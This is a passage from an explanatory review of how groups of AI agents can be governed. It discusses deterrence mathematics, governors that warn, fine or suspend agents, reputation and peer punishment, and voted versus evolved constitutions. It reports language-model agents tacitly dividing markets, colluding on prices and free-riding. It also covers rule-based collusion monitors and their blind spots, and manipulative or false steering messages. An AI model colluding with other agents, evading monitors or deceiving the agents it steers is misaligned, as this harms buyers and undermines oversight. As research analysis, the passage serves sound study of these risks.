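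One remedy is to adjust the operator's influence during the task, based on feedback from the swarm and the operator. Ashcraft's master's thesis, *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), describes software that does this. The software appeared to work with simulated operators but failed with real people. That is a reason for caution about the sales governor too, which Liss and colleagues tested only on simulated visitors.

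### Does soft steering respect autonomy?

Measures that suit hard constraints, such as the number of refusals, seem to understate how much autonomy agents lose to advice, because the result is always zero. Suppose the laboratory's notice falsely states that 10 hours are left instead of 25. An agent with a 20-hour job postpones it. The governor has refused nothing, but it has deceived the agent into giving up hours that were available.

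De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, try to measure this kind of loss. In their simulation, a language model designs messages that encourage 80 networked agents to cooperate. Every ten steps, a selector chooses one of six candidate messages, many of them deliberately manipulative. They compare three selectors. The first is unconstrained and chooses the message expected to raise cooperation most. The second rejects appeals to fear, false or exaggerated claims and very intense messages, then picks the most intense message left. The third adds a penalty for manipulation and pressure, and also weakens each message's effect and makes it fade sooner. These constraints apply to the system sending the messages, and the agents remain free to choose.

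Their measure of autonomy is

A = 1 − 0.18 × (average of exposure × susceptibility)

Exposure is the amount of influence an agent has accumulated, and susceptibility is how strongly it responds. The last column of the table is the product of the reported averages for cooperation and autonomy.

| Influencer | Cooperation | Autonomy | Cooperation × autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.758 |
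| Filter only | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.770 |
| Unconstrained | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.757 |

The unconstrained influencer chose a fear-based message every time. It produced the most cooperation and the least autonomy, and this ranking held in five repetitions with different random numbers. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that constraints are necessary for cooperation to be ethical.

The trade-off, however, is built into the model. The 80 agents follow a formula instead of running on language models. Exposure times susceptibility raises each agent's probability of cooperating, and the same product lowers its autonomy in the formula above. More influence must therefore produce more cooperation and less autonomy, whatever the messages contain. An honest argument reduces autonomy as much as a frightening lie that adds the same exposure. The choice of 0.18 also keeps the scores high, since an agent of average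 susceptibility at the maximum exposure would still score about 0.5.

The three influencers score almost the same when only cooperation and autonomy count, with the filter alone slightly ahead. De Curtò and de Zarzà's overall score also multiplies in honesty and equal treatment of well-connected and poorly connected agents, which puts the full constraints first at 0.741, against 0.733 for the filter alone and 0.645 for no constraints. The experiment did not include a group without an influencer. Such a group would have an autonomy of exactly 1, and cooperation started at about 0.65, so even the constrained influencer may have increased cooperation by reducing autonomy.

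A follow-up with language-model agents, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), reversed the ranking. Its 30 agents rated how much each message changed their willingness to cooperate. Autonomy was 0.728 with the constrained influencer and 0.856 with the unconstrained one. Cooperation was 0.300 and 0.277 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents often recognised manipulation and became less cooperative in response, which the formula-driven agents could not do.

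The definition of autonomy had changed as well. The new formula is

A = 1 − 0.35 × (share of agents persuaded) − 0.15 × (share who react against the message)

Being persuaded lowers an agent's autonomy score more than twice as much as reacting against a message does. The reported scores imply that the constrained influencer persuaded about 64 per cent of the agents it addressed and the unconstrained one about 23 per cent. The honest messages therefore received the lower autonomy score because they were more convincing. De Curtò and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox" and argue that agents' resistance is no substitute for a filter on what the influencer may say. The result is better evidence that the measure is wrong, since an agent that changes its mind for a good reason has not lost any autonomy. The agents may also have reacted partly to the messages' labels, because the constrained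 influencer's messages were marked as approved by the community and the manipulative ones as urgent warnings.

A better measure would consider how the influence works. One test is whether the steering would still succeed if the agents knew exactly what the governor was doing. An accurate notice of the remaining hours passes, because C has the same reason to wait once it knows why the notice is there. The false notice fails, and so does a fear-based message that works only if the agent doesn't check the facts. SupervisorAgent's hints would probably pass. Its replacements are harder to judge, but they would be easier to defend if the agent could ask for the original text.

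## Does punishing violations keep agents in line?

In the laboratory, agent C can ignore a notice of the remaining hours without penalty, but a sanction would cut its future allowance. Whether that threat deters C depends on how much C gains from the violation, how likely the governor is to catch it, and how much C would lose.

### Agents that punish other agents

Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), asked how a designer can enforce a social law on agents that other people have programmed. In their example, robots from several designers share the tools in a warehouse, and the law requires every robot to put its tools back. A new designer builds a robot that saves time by leaving tools wherever it finishes with them. The warehouse's designer cannot reprogram this robot but controls some of the others, and can program some of those to punish violators.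 The designer fixes the punishing behaviour in advance, and everyone knows about it. If the threat is large enough, no designer gains by breaking the law, so rational designers build robots that obey it and the punishers never have to act.

Brafman and Tennenholtz work out how many punishers this takes when agents meet in random pairs. If both agents in a pair obey the law, each earns 2. If only one obeys, the violator earns 10 and the other loses 10. If neither obeys, both lose 5. A punisher stops obeying the law when it meets a known violator, which leaves the violator with −5. Compared with obeying, a violator therefore gains 8 when it meets an ordinary law-abiding agent and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. The threat is sufficient if

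7 × (number of punishers) > 8 × (number of other law-abiding agents)

The punishers thus have to outnumber the other law-abiding agents. If a violator shares the warehouse with 15 robots, the designer needs nine punishers, because with eight the violator would do just as well by breaking the law as by obeying it. With harsher punishment, fewer punishers are enough. If the violator lost 80 instead of 7 in each meeting with a punisher, the designer would need slightly more than one punisher for every ten ordinary agents. The calculation also assumes that punishers see every violation or hear about it.

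The number of punishers needed also depends on the law. Suppose that two cooperating agents earn 0 each instead of 2, and that the other payoffs stay the same. A law that requires both agents to cooperate then produces the same total payoff as a law that requires one of them to give way, because the agent that gives way loses 10 and the other earns 10. Under the first law, a violator gains 10 in every meeting with an ordinary agent. Under the second, it gains only when it has to give way, and then only by reducing its loss from 10 to 5. If each agent has to give way half the time, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the other agents under the first law but only one-third under the second. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore recommend choosing, among equally efficient laws, the one that leaves the least to gain from cheating.

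### How large must a penalty be?

A governor outside the group can fine a violator directly, without waiting for a punisher to meet it. Suppose an agent earns π_C by violating a rule and π_N by complying. If the governor catches a violator with probability p and the penalty costs it S, violating is worth π_C − pS on average. Complying is at least as good if

π_N ≥ π_C − pS

If Δπ stands for the gain from violating, π_C − π_N, this becomes

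pS ≥ Δπ

Pierucci and colleagues use this deterrence condition to design their governor. For example, if a violation is worth $200 and the governor catches half of all violators, the penalty has to be at least $400. If it catches a quarter, the penalty has to be at least $800, and if it catches one in 20, at least $4,000. But an agent cannot pay more than it has. If the most it can lose is $1,000, a governor that catches fewer than one violator in five cannot deter a $200 violation.

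The condition leaves out wrongful penalties. If the governor also penalises compliant agents with probability q, complying earns only π_N − qS, and the condition becomes

(p − q)S ≥ Δπ

If the governor penalises a violation 50 per cent of the time and an innocent agent 10 per cent of the time, the penalty needed to deter a violation worth $200 to the agent is $500, compared with $400 if it never penalises the innocent. If it penalises the innocent as often as the guilty, no penalty is large enough to deter violations.

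Pierucci and colleagues define Δπ as the gain from one round but p as the chance of triggering a sanction within a monitoring window. If that window lasts five rounds, a violator could collect $1,000 before being sanctioned, so pS has to cover all $1,000.

For punishment to work, agents also have to respond to the threat of it. Yan and colleagues describe earlier agents whose programs explicitly compare the expected value of obeying a norm with that of violating it, taking into account the severity of the sanction and the chance of being caught. A language-model agent may make this comparison, learn from being fined, or do neither.

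### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

In their theoretical paper, Pierucci and colleagues argue that capable agents may treat written rules as optional, and that designers should therefore change what agents gain and lose. Their companion experiment, published in January 2026, tests this idea in a simulated market with two firms and two goods.

The market follows a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. Lin, Ojha and colleagues had already put language-model agents in such a market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), with the rule

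price = 100 − (total output) / 2

In the version with unequal costs, each firm could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. In all ten runs with these costs, each firm still came to dominate the market for the good it made more cheaply, a pattern economists call market division.

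The usual benchmark is the Cournot–Nash outcome, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. With the 2024 figures, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round in that outcome. If each firm made only the good that costs it less to make, and limited its output to keep the price high, it would earn $1,800.

Pierucci and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three configurations and different models in the other three. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The agents had to maximise their firm's long-run profit. They saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes from one round to the next.

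With no governance, the agents received only these instructions. Under the written prohibition, their prompts also contained a constitution that banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but nobody enforced the rules. The last regime added a governor with a published set of states and permitted moves between them, which Pierucci and colleagues call a governance graph. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then fines, then suspension. The governor could impose only the sanctions in the graph.

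The governor's monitor was an ordinary program, not a language model. It looked for four patterns:

- The firms change their output sharply in the same direction at the same time.
- Their outputs stay very similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a good. The measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything.
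- A firm concentrates on one good. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its outputs divided by their average, which is 0 if it makes equal amounts of both goods.

A warning cost nothing. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a set period, such as five rounds.

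In the 2024 figures, a firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so these fines would deter the firm only if the chance of a fine in each round were at least 56 per cent. At the 75 per cent rate, a chance of 26 per cent would be enough, and at the full rate, about 20 per cent.

Firms could also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two consecutive rounds of acceptable conduct earned a credit that could lower a fine by one level. A firm could hold up to three credits, but it got no relief while the concentration index was above 0.65. Pierucci and colleagues included these rules so that a firm caught once would still have a reason to comply.

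### Did the firms stop dividing the market?

Pierucci and colleagues rated each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the Cournot–Nash benchmark. A run was rated severe if, for example, one firm's specialisation exceeded the benchmark by more than 150 per cent.

| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Governor |
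|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above benchmark (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The mean tier was lower under the governor than under either alternative in all six configurations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect was similar whether the firms used the same model or different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that some differences between agents do undermine collusion. Differences in patience are one example, because an agent that cares less about future profits has more reason to stop colluding. The mixed pairs in the Cournot experiment may not have differed enough in these ways.

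The written prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. This is good evidence that a written ban can fail, but the models tested were small, inexpensive ones from 2025. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports similar failures with a small DeepSeek model in a pricing game, but found that the same kind of prompt worked better with the newer GPT-5.4. Bans may therefore work better as models improve at following instructions.

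### What the collusion score misses

The governor's monitor and the collusion score use the same two market statistics. The governor therefore penalised firms for the patterns that the score counts, so a lower score may not mean that buyers were better off. Pierucci and colleagues also chose the schedule of sanctions partly by discarding versions that failed to reduce the highest tiers. They then fixed the design and collected new runs, so the improvement is not just a lucky result from the selection stage.

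The table below gives the score for four possible outcomes of the 2024 game. In each outcome, the two firms mirror each other, so the price is the same for both goods.

| Each firm's output (cheaper good / dearer good) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (Cournot–Nash) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 (most profitable division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
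| 30 / 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

The third row is close to what the agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* often did. They divided the market but produced so much that buyers would have paid less than at the benchmark, and the firms would have gained nothing. This outcome still scores as severe collusion. In the last row, the firms restrict output and charge the full cartel price, but the score shows no evidence of collusion because each firm makes equal amounts of both goods. The monitor might detect that the firms' outputs stay very similar, but the score doesn't measure this.

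Specialisation can also be efficient, because each firm makes the good that costs it $10 less per unit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes to test for collusion by checking whether firms punish a rival that breaks their agreement, since it defines collusion by this enforcement and not by market outcomes. Such a test could distinguish a cartel from two firms that have each found the product they make most cheaply.

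Profits do not settle the question either, because the drop in profit combines lost collusive gains with the fines. Total profit was about 16 per cent lower under the governor than with no governance, a difference of about $13,000 per run. Fines would explain about 7 per cent of that difference if each of the 427 fines was the $200 minimum, and just over half if each was $1,442, the amount in one of the notices that Pierucci and colleagues reproduce.

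Profits can fall even when prices rise. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, telling the DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion more than halved their profits above the competitive level. But the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 because the agents set prices badly and lost sales, which left both firms and buyers worse off. Pierucci and colleagues would need to compare prices and output across the three regimes to show that the Cournot governor made the market more useful to buyers.

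### Why did the governor keep issuing fines?

The Cournot governor's published rules did not deter every violation. The governor acted in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines (nearly five per run) and 12 suspensions, though some of the 81 runs may have involved only warnings. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, a sufficient threat never has to be carried out.

The threat may have been too weak, the agents may have needed to experience fines before they changed their behaviour, or the monitor may have flagged firms competing normally. The timing of the fines would help distinguish these explanations. Fines concentrated in the early rounds would suggest that the agents learned, while steady fines would suggest a weak threat or a faulty monitor.

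One notice shows that the sanctions could be ineffective. By round 25, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in penalties and faced a penalty rate of 100 per cent of its profits, but it had not completed a single clean round towards relief. Its last penalty was in round 11, so violations were probably costing it less than the 100 per cent rate suggests.

The governor rarely used suspension, its harshest sanction. It rejected 244 suspension requests because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. That requirement was sensible in a market with two firms, where suspending one gives the other a monopoly in both goods. Removing an agent can therefore make the group less useful, even when the agent deserves it.

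The governed firms also received information that the others did not. Each round, they got a notice that listed their own status, their rival's status, and any penalties they had paid. It also included advice to diversify across goods and the number of clean rounds they still needed. The written prohibition also banned market division, but its text was the same every round and gave no feedback. The notices alone might have reduced specialisation.

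Separating these effects would require at least four groups: one with neither notices nor fines, one with notices alone, one with fines alone, and one with both. A fifth group could receive fines of the same size and frequency, but at random. If its firms also became less specialised, deterrence could not explain the change. Researchers would have to record fines and pre-fine profits separately, and judge the results by something the monitor does not use, such as prices. Pierucci and colleagues varied the prominence of fines and the timing of credits when they chose their design, but their comparison of the three regimes has no group that received notices without fines.

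### Warnings and hidden penalties compared

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) came closer to separating the two effects. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. In one condition, their prompts warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices, but no penalties followed. In another, the agents received no warning, but a hidden penalty reduced the profits they saw.

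The table shows average prices in the last 50 periods on a scale where 0 is the competitive price ($1.47) and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge ($1.93). Each figure is an average of seven runs. Garra used two prompts. One told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more.

| Condition | "Profitability" prompt | "Lower price" prompt |
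|---|---|---|
| No governor | 0.569 | −0.166 |
| Warning only | 0.242 | −0.044 |
| Hidden penalty only | 0.080 | −0.091 |

With the "profitability" prompt, the warning reduced overpricing about two-thirds as much as the penalty did, which supports the suspicion that notices could explain part of the Cournot result. The penalty worked even though the agents did not know about it, so a sanction can change behaviour without an explicit threat. With the other prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, so there was no overpricing for either measure to remove.

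The hidden penalty followed a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price an established cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do lower it. Garra's penalty multiplied each firm's running total of overcharges by a probability of detection, which rose with sustained overpricing.

Garra's formulas can be used to check the deterrence condition. At the monopoly price, each firm would earn about 11.5 more per period than at the competitive price but would eventually pay a penalty of about 16.3, so the condition holds. If the firms instead kept their prices 40 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each would gain about 6.8 and pay only about 2.2. Moderate collusion would still have been profitable, but the agents stopped well short of it. They may have reacted to falling profits without working out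 which price was best. A governor that relies on the condition should check it for small violations as well as for the largest one.

These results are preliminary because Garra used one model and did not test the warning and the penalty together. The penalty also depends on the same prices that measure the outcome, though this matters less than in the Cournot experiment because prices are what buyers care about. Garra also tried adding a third seller that picked random prices close to the competitive level. This pushed the agents' prices below a competitive benchmark recalculated for three sellers, so changing the market may work better than punishing the sellers in it. However, it is a larger intervention because someone has to run the extra seller.

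*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a less favourable result for fines. In the same kind of pricing game, a language model acting as a "Warden" could fine the two firms. Their profits averaged 0.393 with the Warden and 0.442 without it, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. This difference is well within the margin of error. The paper contrasts it with the larger effect in the Cournot market, and notes that profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments.

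One explanation is that the fines were too small to meet the deterrence condition. Without the Warden, the firms earned an average of 27.4 per period, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price, so about 18 per cent of their profit came from overpricing. The Warden's fines were generally only a few per cent of profit. Even perfectly targeted fines of that size would leave the firms with most of the gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against punishment in general, but it shows that a governor with the power to fine may not use it enough.

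## Can incentives inside the group replace a governor?

An outside enforcer such as the Warden takes resources to run. A group could save those resources if its members enforced the rules on one another. In the laboratory, A and B could stop lending processor-hours to C after it overspends. This works only if A and B can find out what C did and have a reason to stop lending.

### Reputation

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied agents that never meet the same partner twice. In each round of their donation game, agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient with a new partner. The agent it helped can never return the favour, so any help it receives must come from other agents.

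Suppose that donors help only agents with a good record. An agent that gives now pays c and receives b one round later. If γ is the value it places on the next round relative to this one, that benefit is worth γ × b today. An agent that refuses saves c but receives nothing from then on. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

γ ≥ c / b

If a gift takes 1 point from the giver and is worth 4 to the recipient, for example, agents will give as long as they value the next round at least a quarter as much as this one.

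The condition is not enough on its own. If only the two partners know what happened, a refusal has no consequences, and self-interested agents never give. They also never give if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect their record in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Public gossip can replace a complete public record if recipients report truthfully. But even then, it is still a stable outcome for everyone to refuse, because an agent gains nothing by giving if the others ignore the gossip.

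The record also has to distinguish refusing to help a cheat from refusing to help an agent that hasn't cheated. If refusing a cheat damages an agent's reputation, the agent may prefer to help, and the cheat then goes unpunished.

Zhu and colleagues gave language-model agents a public log for gossip, where recipients could praise or criticise donors in five tones. Without gossip, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave, while those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8 per cent of the time and those on GPT-4o Mini 36 per cent. Gossip increased cooperation, and the agents gradually shunned persistent defectors. Reasoning models tended to give when their reputation made it worthwhile and to refuse otherwise, while chat models sometimes gave when they had nothing to gain. This suggests the free-riding reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may partly reflect the agents' incentives.

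*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a related system in which agents use gossip and their own experience to choose partners. A free-rider can lose all its partners.

Reputation needs some support from outside the group. Someone has to maintain a channel that every agent can read, and an agent must not be able to escape its record by changing its name. If agents can change names, giving strangers the benefit of the doubt lets cheaters start over, while withholding it makes it hard for honest newcomers to find partners.

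Reputation also enforces whatever the members value. One of the German petrol stations, for example, could earn a good reputation with the others by keeping its prices high.

### Punishment by peers

Agents can also punish a member that breaks a rule, at some loss to themselves. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises experiments in which this kind of punishment sustained cooperation among people. In those experiments, people also chose to join groups that allowed it.

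In the public goods game from the second section, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by keeping its 10 tokens instead of contributing them. Niranjani and colleagues use a version in which agents can punish one another, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. If three agents spend one token each, the free-rider loses nine, which is more than it gained by not contributing. If it then starts contributing, each of the other five agents gains 2.5 tokens a round, whether or not it helped pay for the punishment. Every agent would therefore prefer the others to pay. *Corrupted by Reasoning* calls this a second-order dilemma, because paying for punishment is itself a contribution to the group.

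Language-model agents do not seem to respond to peer punishment as people do. In people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In the paper's simulations, the same option lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents also showed almost no tendency to retaliate in the round after a punishment.

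The size of the penalty matters too. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the language model chose how severe punishments were. When the researchers intervened from outside and set higher penalties, the agents moved to cooperative strategies. These agents reliably followed assigned strategies, so the experiment shows that they can carry out a punishment scheme but not that they would devise a good one.

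### Markets with accountable members

An agent in a market has a reason to behave well if cheating would lose it future business. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make markets the first layer of a plan for governing large networks of agents. They worry that many limited agents with different skills and tools could together develop general abilities that none has alone. No developer would have tested that combined system, and it might be hard to trace who was responsible for any harm it did.

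Their market therefore includes a good deal of outside control. It is separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data through approved channels, and people check outputs such as payments and code before they take effect. The plan also adds monitoring, regulation and safeguards for individual agents. Pierucci and colleagues present their own framework, which relies on an outside enforcer, as a response to this proposal.

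*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a market completely sealed off from the outside world would be useless, while one linked to the real economy could spread a crisis to it. People outside the market have to decide how separate to keep it.

Accountability also depends on identity. A buyer who receives faulty work needs to know which agent supplied it, and a victim who is owed compensation needs to find an owner who can pay. An agent with a permanent name but no assets and no identifiable owner has little to lose except its future trade, and that loss may not deter it if it expects to make one very profitable fraudulent sale.

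Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. In general, no trading rule can ensure at the same time that every worthwhile sale happens, that neither party loses by taking part, and that the market needs no outside money. One way around this limit is for an outsider to subsidise the trade.

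### When an outsider only pays

An outsider that can pay agents may not need the power to restrict or fine them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz call one version of this k-implementation. To get the agents to choose certain actions, the outsider promises them payments that depend on what everyone does. If they respond as intended, it has to pay at most k, which can be zero.

The two robots on the two-by-two grid collide if they choose the same route. The outsider asks robot 1 to go through the north-east square and robot 2 through the south-west. It promises 2 units to any robot that follows this request and is in a collision anyway. If robot 1 follows the request, it earns 1 when robot 2 does the same and 2 when robot 2 does not. If robot 1 ignores the request, it earns 0 when robot 2 follows it and 1 when robot 2 does not. Following is better in both cases, and the same holds for robot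 2. Both robots therefore follow the request and don't collide, so the outsider pays nothing.

The promise costs the outsider nothing because neither robot gains by departing from the agreed routes once the other follows them. In the public goods game, an agent earns more by free-riding whatever the others do, so the outsider would have to pay each of the six agents at least 7.5 tokens, or 45 a round in total, to secure an outcome that adds only 30 to the group's total. A large enough fine would cost nothing as long as everyone contributed.

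*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes an auction in which each agent reports how much a ban on one of its actions would cost it. A designer then chooses a social law, which is a set of such bans, and pays the agents for accepting it.

In the paper's example, two agents share a storage device, and an error occurs if both write to it at once. The designer assigns a value to each desirable property of the system, such as 30 for never entering the error state. Each ban has a cost of 10 units for agent 1 and 15 for agent 2. The table shows three of the eight laws compared in the paper.

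| Law | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and the agent in control must write | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The last law produces the most value, but its extra bans cost more than the value they add. Shoham and Tennenholtz's designers did not have to weigh this cost because they assumed that agents would obey.

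Only the agents know their costs, so they may exaggerate them. The auction removes the incentive to do so by paying each agent the highest cost it could have reported without losing the sale. If any cost between 0 and 30 is equally likely, the auction compares laws at twice the reported costs to allow for the extra it will have to pay. Among the eight laws in the example, it still picks the one with a profit of 65 in the table. Agent 1 could have reported up to 14 and agent 2 up to 19, so the designer pays 33 in total. Its profit is therefore 57, which is 8 less than if it knew the agents' costs.

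An agent can accept a ban and then break it. Wu and colleagues describe compliance as voluntary because no agent loses by accepting the deal, but once agent 1 has its 14 units, it can still save 10 by writing when it should not. This cannot happen in their mathematics, which assumes that a banned action is no longer available. In practice, the designer would have to either block the banned actions or watch the agents and withhold payment from those that break the law.

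### Rules that agents make for themselves

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without private ownership or direct state control. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and a way for members to change those rules. They also had monitors who answered to the members, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and easy ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities recognised the community's right to organise itself, and large systems consisted of smaller ones.

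Ghoroghi credits Jeremy Pitt and colleagues with showing in 2012 that programmers can write these principles as formal axioms and implement them in societies of software agents. In the laboratory, A, B and C could vote on their daily shares, take turns reading the meter and reduce the next day's share of any agent that used too much. Each agent would have a reason to comply as long as it needed its future share and expected the others to comply.

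The laboratory would still have to provide a reliable meter and honour the agents' decisions. Ghoroghi also notes that such sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. If C can buy processor-hours elsewhere, a smaller share may not matter to it.

An outsider can also write the rules and leave the agents to carry them out. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for such rules. A language model proposes changes to a constitution, simulated agents play a game under each version, and the versions that score best become the starting point for further changes. The search keeps three populations of ten constitutions and runs for 30 iterations.

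The game had six agents in two teams, which gathered materials for building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least. Kumar and colleagues scored each group by

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The evolved constitution scored 0.556. A constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the task scored 0.332.

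The evolved rules were more specific. The last major improvement was a rule to deposit materials before doing anything else, which stopped agents from talking or exploring while carrying materials their team needed. Communication and other social actions fell from 62.2 to 0.9 per cent of all actions, and teams completed 91 per cent of their projects, up from 30 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from better work instructions rather than a better way to settle conflicts.

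### Voted rules against evolved rules

Niranjani and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Internal vs. External*. Six agents, all running on the language model GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games: a similar grid game, the public goods game, or a trading game in which each agent knew only its own needs. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one and voted on amendments every ten turns. The rest received a constitution that the evolutionary search had produced in advance. Each combination ran ten times, for 90 runs in total.

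Niranjani and colleagues used another 90 runs to test what happens when incentives change. The search had produced its public goods rules for a multiplier of 1.5. The researchers then used the same rules with a multiplier of 1, where contributions don't change the total, and 0.75, where they reduce it. The voting agents knew which multiplier applied. The table gives the average stability scores.

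| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the grid game and in the main public goods comparison, every group with evolved rules scored higher than every group with voted rules. In trading, the differences could easily be due to chance. A good trade depends on what the two agents need, so a general rule may not help much. Even the evolved rules for trading were mostly mild advice, such as accepting fair offers.

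At a multiplier of 0.75, the evolved rules came last. They required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. The agents therefore lost a quarter of their income. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that evolved rules perform better in the conditions they were designed for, while voted rules adapt better to change.

### What did the agents actually do?

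Scores for different multipliers are hard to compare because productivity is measured against what the group would earn if everyone contributed everything. That benchmark is 15 tokens per agent per round at a multiplier of 1.5 but 7.5 at 0.75. The evolved rules therefore scored almost the same at both multipliers, even though the agents earned half as much at 0.75.

The agents' behaviour can be roughly reconstructed from the results for individual runs. Productivity in these games reaches at most 0.75 under full contribution, apparently because the average includes agents the overseer has removed, which no longer earn anything. Each token an agent spends on punishment takes three from the target, so four are lost in total.

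At a multiplier of 1, contributions cannot change the group's wealth, so any shortfall must come from punishment. Groups without rules fell short by about 230 tokens per run, which implies that they spent about 58 tokens on punishment. The appendix lists conflict as zero in all these runs, but the stability scores are slightly lower than they would be with no conflict, and the difference also implies spending of about 58 tokens. The agreement suggests that the method is sound. The table gives estimates from the same method for the other two multipliers, using the second set of 90 runs.

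| Multiplier | Rules | Share of tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | about 14% | about 55 |
| 1.5 | Voted | about 34% | about 20 |
| 1.5 | Evolved | about 97% | about 3 |
| 0.75 | None | about 1% | about 72 |
| 0.75 | Voted | about 35% | about 16 |
| 0.75 | Evolved | about 99% | about 0 |

These estimates cast doubt on the claim that voted rules adapted to the incentives. Groups with voted rules contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributions created wealth or destroyed it. Groups without rules did adapt, and almost stopped contributing when it became wasteful. They still scored lower than the voting groups at 0.75, because they lost more wealth by punishing one another than the voting groups lost through contributions and punishment combined.

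The estimates also leave the role of punishment unclear. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' advantage to the rule on punishing free-riders, which no voting group proposed. Yet agents with the evolved rules hardly ever punished anyone, and agents with no rules punished the most and contributed little. The threat of punishment may have kept the evolved groups contributing, or the agents may simply have followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Testing the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would help to distinguish these explanations.

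### Penalties without an enforcer

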